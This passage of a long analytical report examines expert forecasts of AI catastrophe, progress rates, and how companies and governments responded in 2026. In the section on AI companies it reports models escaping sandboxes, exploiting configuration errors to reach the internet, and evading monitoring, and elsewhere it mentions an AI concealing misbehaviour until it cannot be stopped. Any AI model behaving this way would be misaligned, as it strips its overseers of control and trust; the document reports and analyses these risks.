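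Both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so higher scores will not settle this argument. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar problems and tasks with many steps. If those models still fail when a problem differs from their training data, the case for a new approach is stronger.

Reliability matters because a system that succeeds half the time needs a person to check everything it does. METR measures time horizons for software tasks, much as AISI does for hacking. The horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and recent data suggest faster growth.

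The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes

log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings

or about 17 months if each takes seven months, which leads to autumn 2027. During the survey, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same calculation from that point leads to early 2027. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow down, or doubted that the trend would hold for longer tasks. LEAP's median expert had also set too low a forecast for a difficult coding test a few months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What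 Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A third dispute is about what happens once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Better AI could then produce still better AI, and years of progress might take months. The earlier objection about bottlenecks in science applies here too, because faster programming will save little time if researchers have to wait for chips, data or the results of long training runs. Sarma and colleagues add that if new ideas are becoming harder to find, automating more of the research might only keep progress at its current pace. The best evidence is in AI companies' internal records, which outsiders cannot see.

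Two experts who both expect "gradual" progress can appear to agree even if one of them has dramatic change in mind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow "takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over four years, growing by 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast annual growth of 3.5% by the late 2040s even if AI progress is rapid.

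### How much pace can change a forecast of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario forecasts concern the catastrophe described earlier, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Slow progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to workers, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The first two columns of figures show the median expert's answers, and the last two are calculated from them.

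| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow | If rapid progress is 25% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 4% |

Suppose everyone accepts the figures for slow and rapid progress and disagrees only about which world is coming. If *r* is the probability that someone gives to rapid progress, their forecast for 2100 is

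10% × r + 2% × (1 − r)

Someone certain of slow progress would forecast a 2% chance of harm, and someone certain of rapid progress would forecast 10%, so different expectations about pace cannot alone explain a gap of more than fivefold. Most people are less certain, which narrows the range. If one person gave rapid progress a 10% chance and another gave it 90%, their forecasts would be 2.8% and 9.2%, a ratio of about three.

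Real disagreements are often much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports the median estimates mentioned earlier, 20% and 0.12%, for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. These differ by a factor of about 170, so if pace accounted for a factor of five, other beliefs would still have to account for a factor of more than thirty. Both estimates also lie outside LEAP's range of 2% to 10%, so no view about pace could produce either of them from LEAP's figures. The comparison is rough, because an existential catastrophe is a different event from the death of a tenth of humanity.

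The pace of AI progress matters more for short-term forecasts. A catastrophe by 2030 is over twelve times as likely in the rapid scenario, because an AI system that can only assist people has few ways to kill hundreds of millions of them within a few years. Even if progress is slow in the 2020s, AI has plenty of time to become more dangerous by 2050 or 2100. So two people's disagreement about the next five years could come largely from different expectations about pace, even if their disagreement about the century does not.

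The last column of the table shows the forecast that follows from the other figures if a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. A forecaster could therefore give 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without contradicting the scenario figures.

The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. In the slow scenario, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Combined with the 2% risk from AI, that share implies a total of nearly 7%, again with about 5 points from other causes. The experts seem to have changed their forecasts for AI between the scenarios while keeping their forecasts for other causes about the same.

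### What the calculation leaves out

A median can hide people whose forecasts depend far more on pace. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Bruno | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Chloe | 5% | 30% | 6 |

The medians are 2% and 10%, the same as LEAP's for 2100. But pace makes no difference to Amina's forecast, while Bruno's would change a hundredfold. The fivefold limit assumes that people share the median answers, which the panel did not say. Because individual answers can differ from the medians in this way, the median of a group's overall forecasts may not equal the weighted average of its two scenario medians.

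LEAP also has a middle scenario, in which AI is an effective collaborator. In the panel's first survey, the average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for the middle. If the middle scenario's risk by 2100 is between 2% and 10%, the weighted average over all three scenarios is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The earlier table treats all progress short of rapid as slow, so its 4% may be too low by almost half. The outer limits of 2% and 10% stay the same.

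A more serious limit is that the scenarios end in 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until then but AGI in 2040 and someone who thinks AI will never get much further both belong in the slow scenario. Suppose the risk by 2100 is 0.1% if AI never gets beyond the slow scenario and 10% if it reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario at any point this century. Two people who accept both figures but disagree about whether AI will reach those abilities this century could give risk estimates that differ a hundredfold. The calculation therefore limits only how much of the disagreement about risk can come from different expectations about progress up to 2030, and expectations about the rest of the century could explain more.

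LEAP's median expert does not seem to think this way, however. In the spring survey, the median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, slow progress in the 2020s would postpone most of the risk, and the forecast for 2100 would not be far below 10%, but the experts said 2%. Part of the drop may reflect the shorter time people would live with AGI, or the rapid scenario's inclusion of physical work. But the panellists' written reasons point to another explanation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

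The fivefold effect reflects expectations about technology, but also a belief that people will use extra years to make AI safer. A forecaster who expects governments to waste those years should see less difference between the two scenarios. One who expects governments to act quickly whatever happens might also see little difference, but would consider the risk much lower in both. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident.

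### What LEAP's experts disagree about

As mentioned earlier, Murphy and colleagues traced about half of the spread in LEAP's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty. For many questions, each expert gave a central estimate along with a lower and a higher one. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance into two parts:

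total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance between their average forecasts

Across the first three surveys, 49% of the variance in forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For example, the pooled forecasts of the share of American working hours that AI would assist in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty. A typical expert's own uncertainty was therefore about 16 points, and the disagreement between experts was about 15.

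Even if all the experts agreed on their central estimates, about half of the variance would remain. The figures may also help explain why many people don't commit to one pace of progress. Someone who thinks both slow and rapid progress are possible has to average over them, which brings their overall forecast closer to other people's.

The variance result does not show why the experts disagree. Two people may give different forecasts of AI use at work because they expect AI to have different abilities, or because they expect firms to adopt the same abilities at different speeds. Karger and colleagues could separate these causes for economic forecasts because they asked for forecasts within each scenario, and they found that different expectations about the pace of AI contributed very little to the disagreement.

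A further problem is that LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute initially reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. After readers objected, including in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

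Experts with very different expectations about the pace of AI can give the same survey answer. Suppose one expert is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 30% of the panel will call this rapid. She answers 30%, although she sees almost no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. A colleague thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. He might also answer 30%, because that is the average share he expects.

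Critics also thought that the slow scenario included too much progress to serve as the minimum, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. One of the researchers replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some panellists believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, part of their apparent disagreement about pace is about the starting point.

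This doesn't affect the fivefold limit, which doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks rapid progress is, but it weakens the match between LEAP's 23% and the one-quarter weight in the table. Karger and colleagues asked economists for probabilities directly, and their average for rapid progress was 14%. Using 14% instead of 25% lowers the combined forecast for 2100 from 4% to about 3%, a small change compared with the gaps between individuals.

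### Why pace matters differently for each harm

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a poor guide to when each of the four harms might occur. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system with some ability first exists, when people use that ability in products or at work, and when it measurably changes society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

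For the labour market, a central question is how long AI takes to be widely used once it is capable enough. Factories took two to four decades to become clearly more productive after they began adopting electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. AI spreads more easily in some respects. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But reorganising a company around AI takes longer than opening an account. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial shows that people can misjudge whether a technology is saving them time.

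The strongest argument for expecting faster adoption is that AGI could do much of the adapting itself. An AI system that could learn a firm's procedures as a new employee would, and write the software to connect itself to older systems, would remove some of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity. It would not remove the need for regulatory approval, new factories or public acceptance. Today's adoption figures can't settle the argument because they come from systems that still need people to do most of the adapting.

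Cyberattacks depend far less on widespread adoption of AI, because one group with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations even if hardly any ordinary firm uses that model. The pace of AI progress matters mainly relative to how quickly defenders can fix their systems. Defenders with five years to replace old equipment may keep up with improvements that would overwhelm them if they arrived within a year. However, LEAP's forecasts of ordinary cybercrime depended far less on that pace than its forecasts of catastrophe did.

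AGI timelines are least useful for predicting biological attacks. An AI system could help someone make a pathogen while remaining worse than people at most jobs, and AI passed the virologists' troubleshooting test years before most of the forecasters expected. Two people who agree that AGI is decades away can therefore disagree about the biological risk in 2028, which depends on how soon AI can help with the particular steps that still stop attackers.

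The risk of losing control may depend more on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to far more capable systems than on when human-level AI arrives. If that takes ten years, developers can find dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and try to correct it before they build stronger ones. If it takes a few months, they may have to rely on methods they have never tested on such capable systems. Much of this progress could also happen inside an AI company before it releases anything. Slow adoption in the wider economy would then offer little protection, and outsiders who judged the pace of AI by the products on sale would learn about the change too late.

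## How much comes from different expectations about how society will respond?

Besides the pace of AI, the interim report gave two reasons for the disagreement. Researchers differ about what steps society will take against the harms and about how well those steps will work. Timing also matters, because a forecaster who is sure that governments will pass good laws may still expect a disaster to happen first.

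### Three beliefs inside one forecast

Let *R* be the probability of some harm by a certain date if nobody takes new measures against it. Let *q* be the probability that people do take measures, *t* the share of the danger that still lies ahead when the measures begin, and *e* the share of that remaining danger that they remove. The forecast is then roughly

R × (1 − q × t × e)

If *R* is 10% and each of the other three is 90%, the forecast is 2.7%. Lowering any one of the three to 30% raises the forecast to 7.6%. Three people could therefore all forecast 7.6% if one doubts that governments will act, another thinks they will act too late, and the third thinks their measures won't work. A good experiment on safeguards might change the third person's mind, but it would give the other two little reason to change theirs.

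The formula also implies that people who agree about the underlying danger will seldom differ a hundredfold just because they expect different responses from society. Someone who expects no measures at all would give a probability of 10%. An optimist who puts *q*, *t* and *e* at 95% each would give 1.4%, about a seventh as much. To get to 0.1%, a hundredth of the first figure, the optimist would have to put all three above 99.6%.

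The effect of society's response also depends on the forecast's end date. If the danger is constant from the start of 2027 and new rules take effect at the start of 2029, half of the danger up to the end of 2030 comes before the rules, but only about 3% of the danger up to the end of 2100 does. Someone who trusts that governments will eventually act therefore has good reason to be calmer about the century than about the next few years.

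### What the Delphi panel expected measures to achieve

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to forecast each risk twice, once under business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. Experts on average gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but only five if those efforts were made.

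| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 1.6 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 2.4 |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. One expert said inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems. Another said power centralisation is hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

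If two people accepted these averages, but one was certain that governments and companies would make such efforts and the other was certain they wouldn't, their estimates would differ by a factor of about two. The pace of AI made a larger, fivefold difference to LEAP's long-range forecasts. Biosecurity experts thought safeguards could do much more, removing about nine-tenths of the extra risk of an epidemic. But they were judging specific, strict measures, while the Delphi study's brief description could cover anything from an incident-reporting scheme to a licensing law.

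The steepest fall is for competition, partly because the scenario assumes that all the competitors make an effort to address the risks, which would already mean racing less recklessly. Many pessimists doubt that they would make that effort.

These figures are not evidence that any mitigation works. Saeri and colleagues did not test any mitigations or ask the experts which ones would be effective or feasible. The average severity fell for all 24 risks, but someone who rates the same risk with and without sensible precautions would hardly rate it higher with them. The probabilities of catastrophe fell most for risks where they started high. Those risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or their probabilities may just have had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish these explanations.

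"Business as usual" also refers to practices as of late 2025, when the experts answered. Those practices did not include much of what companies and governments did in 2026, and neither column of the table describes the world as it stood a year later.

### Will a government block a release?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The typical panellist therefore thought it about as likely as not that the Delphi study's five years would pass without any such restriction.

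Panellists who expected an early date took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as proof that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was the EU's new powers over AI models, due in August 2026. Those who expected a late date argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies withhold models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may publish it.

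Two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department barred everyone but US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The department allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted its restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

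The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because the models were already out. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the directive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. On the day the department eased its restrictions, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of trusted partners at the Trump administration's request (*OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026)). This request did affect a first release, but it was not an order. Two forecasters with the same expectations of the government could give quite different dates if only one counts informal pressure.

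### Would a smaller disaster bring protection first?

Some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules before a global catastrophe. This would require a smaller disaster to happen early enough for governments to act, and to resemble the larger one closely enough that the rules also protect against it.

LEAP's median estimates for a harmful AI-driven event, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, give a rough idea of how likely an early warning is. If such events were unrelated to global catastrophes, the chance of having had no warning would be about two in three for a catastrophe in 2035 and two in five for one in 2050. The two are probably connected, since a world with AI that can kill hundreds of millions of people should also have more small disasters. That makes a warning more likely, but these estimates don't justify treating it as certain.

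A warning can also be much smaller than LEAP's threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody, but OpenAI still paused some of its training. People who count incidents of that size can argue that warnings are already occurring and that companies are acting on them.

How useful a warning is depends on the harm. Unemployment builds up over months and governments measure it, so they would almost certainly see mass job losses coming, whether or not they responded well. A cyberattack that blacked out one region would give every country a reason to protect its power network, though it might not lead anyone to improve the screening of DNA orders. The first successful biological attack could itself be the large disaster, because a pathogen spreads. If an AI system behaved well until people could no longer stop it, there might be no smaller failure to learn from. An expert can therefore consistently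 expect warnings to help with job losses but not with loss of control.

### "Normal technology" and the reply to it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for expecting society to cope. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages. They expect adoption to be slow because people and organisations have to change how they work, and slowest in high-stakes fields such as medicine, where rules and liability already apply. Slow adoption would let people find and correct mistakes before giving AI more responsibility.

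Narayanan and Kapoor also expect existing institutions and defences to provide much of the protection. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a swindler's, but a spam filter can catch the swindler's message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They therefore favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from a shock and recovering quickly, over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also do not think competition always rewards recklessness. In the self-driving car industry, for example, Waymo outlasted Uber and Cruise, which had worse safety records.

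Narayanan and Kapoor expect *q*, *t* and *e* in the formula all to be fairly high without drastic new laws. Saeri and colleagues instead see a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Their co-author Peter Slattery adds in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that AI labs and governments have "limited incentives to slow down", and that laws and treaties may therefore become necessary.

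The comparison with cars fits some harms better than others. A dangerous car injures its maker's own customers in public, so the maker soon loses business. If a model helps someone break into a stranger's computer, the victim is not the developer's customer, and it may be hard to show which model was involved. Market pressure on the developer is much weaker in that case, so more depends on regulators.

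Regulators also have to know what they are regulating. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, points out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* similarly concludes from Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report that capabilities are advancing faster than institutional safeguards and that countries have no consistent baseline for managing the risks.

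Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for labour-market harms, which depend most on AI adoption. But their practical advice applies whether adoption is slow or quick. Faster software repairs and backup payment systems would reduce the damage from a cyberattack either way.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Both sides can cite company behaviour in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and other reports, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence for the pessimists because Anthropic explicitly made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

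By the autumn, though, several companies had held back from training or releasing models, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. At the end of that month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

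OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach based on offline environments.

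Outsiders have not confirmed how well the repairs work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

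The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading company will stop when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that it will stop in time, since the August pause came only after agents had broken into another company. A pessimist may see the 11 days as a sign that the company was rushing to resume competing, while an optimist may see them as a sign that engineers found and fixed a fault. Whether similar escapes happen again would help to settle which interpretation is right.

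In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. This is the better case for the optimists, because the company acted on its own checks before any customer had the model.

Chinese companies also became more cautious. In October, the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were releasing models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Alibaba also kept the weights of its latest flagship private. The proposal alone seems to have changed what firms released,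 which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition prevents all restraint. But one analyst quoted in the article attributes the government's interest to strategic control of a valuable technology, and earlier open models remain available to attackers.

### What governments did

The US federal government relied mainly on requests and voluntary agreements. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and let the government see certain models before anyone else outside the company. The directive against Anthropic followed ten days later. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

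The directive shows that the US government can act within days, which supports people who expect a quick response to danger. Its reversal supports those who doubt such responses will last. The accord is evidence that the companies and the government accept the need for outside checks, but a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The accord will be stronger evidence if auditors find serious problems and companies delay releases as a result.

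Congress passed none of the stronger proposals. In June, two House members published a draft bill that would have required regular outside audits of leading developers, but would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet, but thought it unlikely to progress. In September, senators discussed a bill that would have let the government block dangerous models, with a right of appeal to a federal court. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* reports that the bill did not advance after the election recess.

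Some states went further than the national government. California and New York require transparency from the largest developers, and Illinois lawmakers passed a bill under which auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. These measures support the view that someone will act even when the national government doesn't. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a 2026 RAND report by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, advises decision-makers to concentrate on promising approaches that need no federal involvement. The state measures are less encouraging on timing, since New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Transparency also doesn't ensure that a company's safety plan is strong enough.

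In October, Anthropic asked California to go further and let state officials seek a court order blocking a model if testing found a serious risk to society. The company had dropped its promise to stop on its own, but it was willing to let a court stop it along with its competitors. A company facing a collective-action problem would behave this way, which suggests that binding rules could get companies to stop where voluntary promises can't.

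The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026).

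Narayanan and Kapoor could point to this as an example of an institution doing its job, because it had legal powers ready and began to use them within weeks. A pessimist could reply that regulators were asking about incidents that had happened months earlier. Both sides would learn most from a case in which the Commission thought a model was unsafe and its developer disagreed.

Most of these events are evidence of whether people act. Many companies and governments did, more often than a strict reading of "business as usual" would suggest. Far fewer of the events show whether the action came early enough, and almost none show how much danger it removed. A forecaster who had doubted that anyone would respond should therefore have raised *q* during 2026, but has much less reason to change *e*.

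### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the programmers exaggerated the danger.

If governments act on a warning about AI, the outcome may not show whether the warning was right. Suppose Leila gives a disaster by 2030 a 20% chance if nobody takes new measures and a 4% chance if governments adopt strict rules. Marc thinks the danger was always small and says 3% either way. Governments hear Leila's warning and adopt the rules, and no disaster happens. With the rules in place, she had given that result a 96% chance and Marc had given it 97%, so it is almost no evidence of which of them understood the danger better.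 If governments had ignored her and no disaster had happened, that would have counted somewhat more in Marc's favour, because she had given it only an 80% chance.

How accurate Leila looks depends on which forecasts she published. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If she published only the 20%, she scores 0.2², or 0.04, and looks like a much worse forecaster than Marc, who scores 0.0009. If she published both figures with their conditions, only the 4% applies, and she scores 0.0016.

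Conditions can also become an excuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. Leila should therefore say beforehand which measures would lower her forecast and by what date governments would need to adopt them. She should also name evidence that observers could find if the danger is real, such as a number of serious attempts that the safeguards block. If governments adopt the measures and nobody ever finds a blocked attempt, Marc has the better case.

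Many warnings are vague about which policies they assume. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the "default trajectory" a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. This implies that a different course could be safer. But the default changes whenever governments act, so someone reading the claim at the end of 2026 can't tell whether the default includes the EU's new powers.

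Forecasts about named policies are more specific, which makes them easier to check or dispute. Participants at a 2023 workshop gave a 7% chance that a policy restricting APIs, the interfaces through which programmers use AI models, would exist by 2027. They also expected several of the proposed hardware policies to have little effect on the number of leading AI companies (*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*).

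Even a forecast with a clear policy condition can mislead, because governments tend to act when they see danger. Suppose that, without restrictions, AI has a 10% chance of causing disaster in half of possible futures and a 1% chance in the other half. Governments restrict it in 80% of the more dangerous futures and 20% of the less dangerous ones, and restrictions always halve the risk. The chance of disaster is then 4.1% in futures with restrictions and 2.8% in futures without them, because most of the restricted futures were more dangerous to begin with. A forecaster who wants to show what a policy would achieve therefore has to estimate the risk with and without it for the same level of danger.

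## Have debate and the record of past forecasts narrowed the disagreement?

Talking should bring people closer if one of them has missed an argument, and events should eventually show who was right if they disagree about facts. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has paid experts and superforecasters to persuade one another, and has checked their predictions as the deadlines passed. The discussions changed hardly anyone's views. The checks revealed large errors about AI progress, but so far they provide little evidence about who is right about harm.

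### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with deadlines as late as 2100. Participants worked in teams, refined their forecasts over four stages, and wrote out their reasons for others to read.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. Under this method, participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast, and score better the closer they get. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants could earn bonuses if they predicted these forecasts well and also wrote persuasive rationales.

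Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians:

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

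In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months "neither side materially moved the other's views". They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for decades.

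As support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later, when AI is more capable. They also observe that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is harder to explain by such a belief.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One said that teams had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects. A reader added that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

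Reciprocal scoring gave the superforecasters some apparent support, because people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who were best at this gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

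A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Extending the deadline to 2200 reduced the ratio more than assuming AGI had, with medians of 3% and 7%, so that the experts' was just over twice the superforecasters'.

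### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

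They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people survive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything would not count, although it would count in AI Impacts' survey.

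Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small movement owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their greater optimism about society's response fits the interim report's explanation, but it came from the news rather than the debate.

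The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against Field's suggestion that sceptics mostly don't know the research. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

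### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant would expect knowing the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

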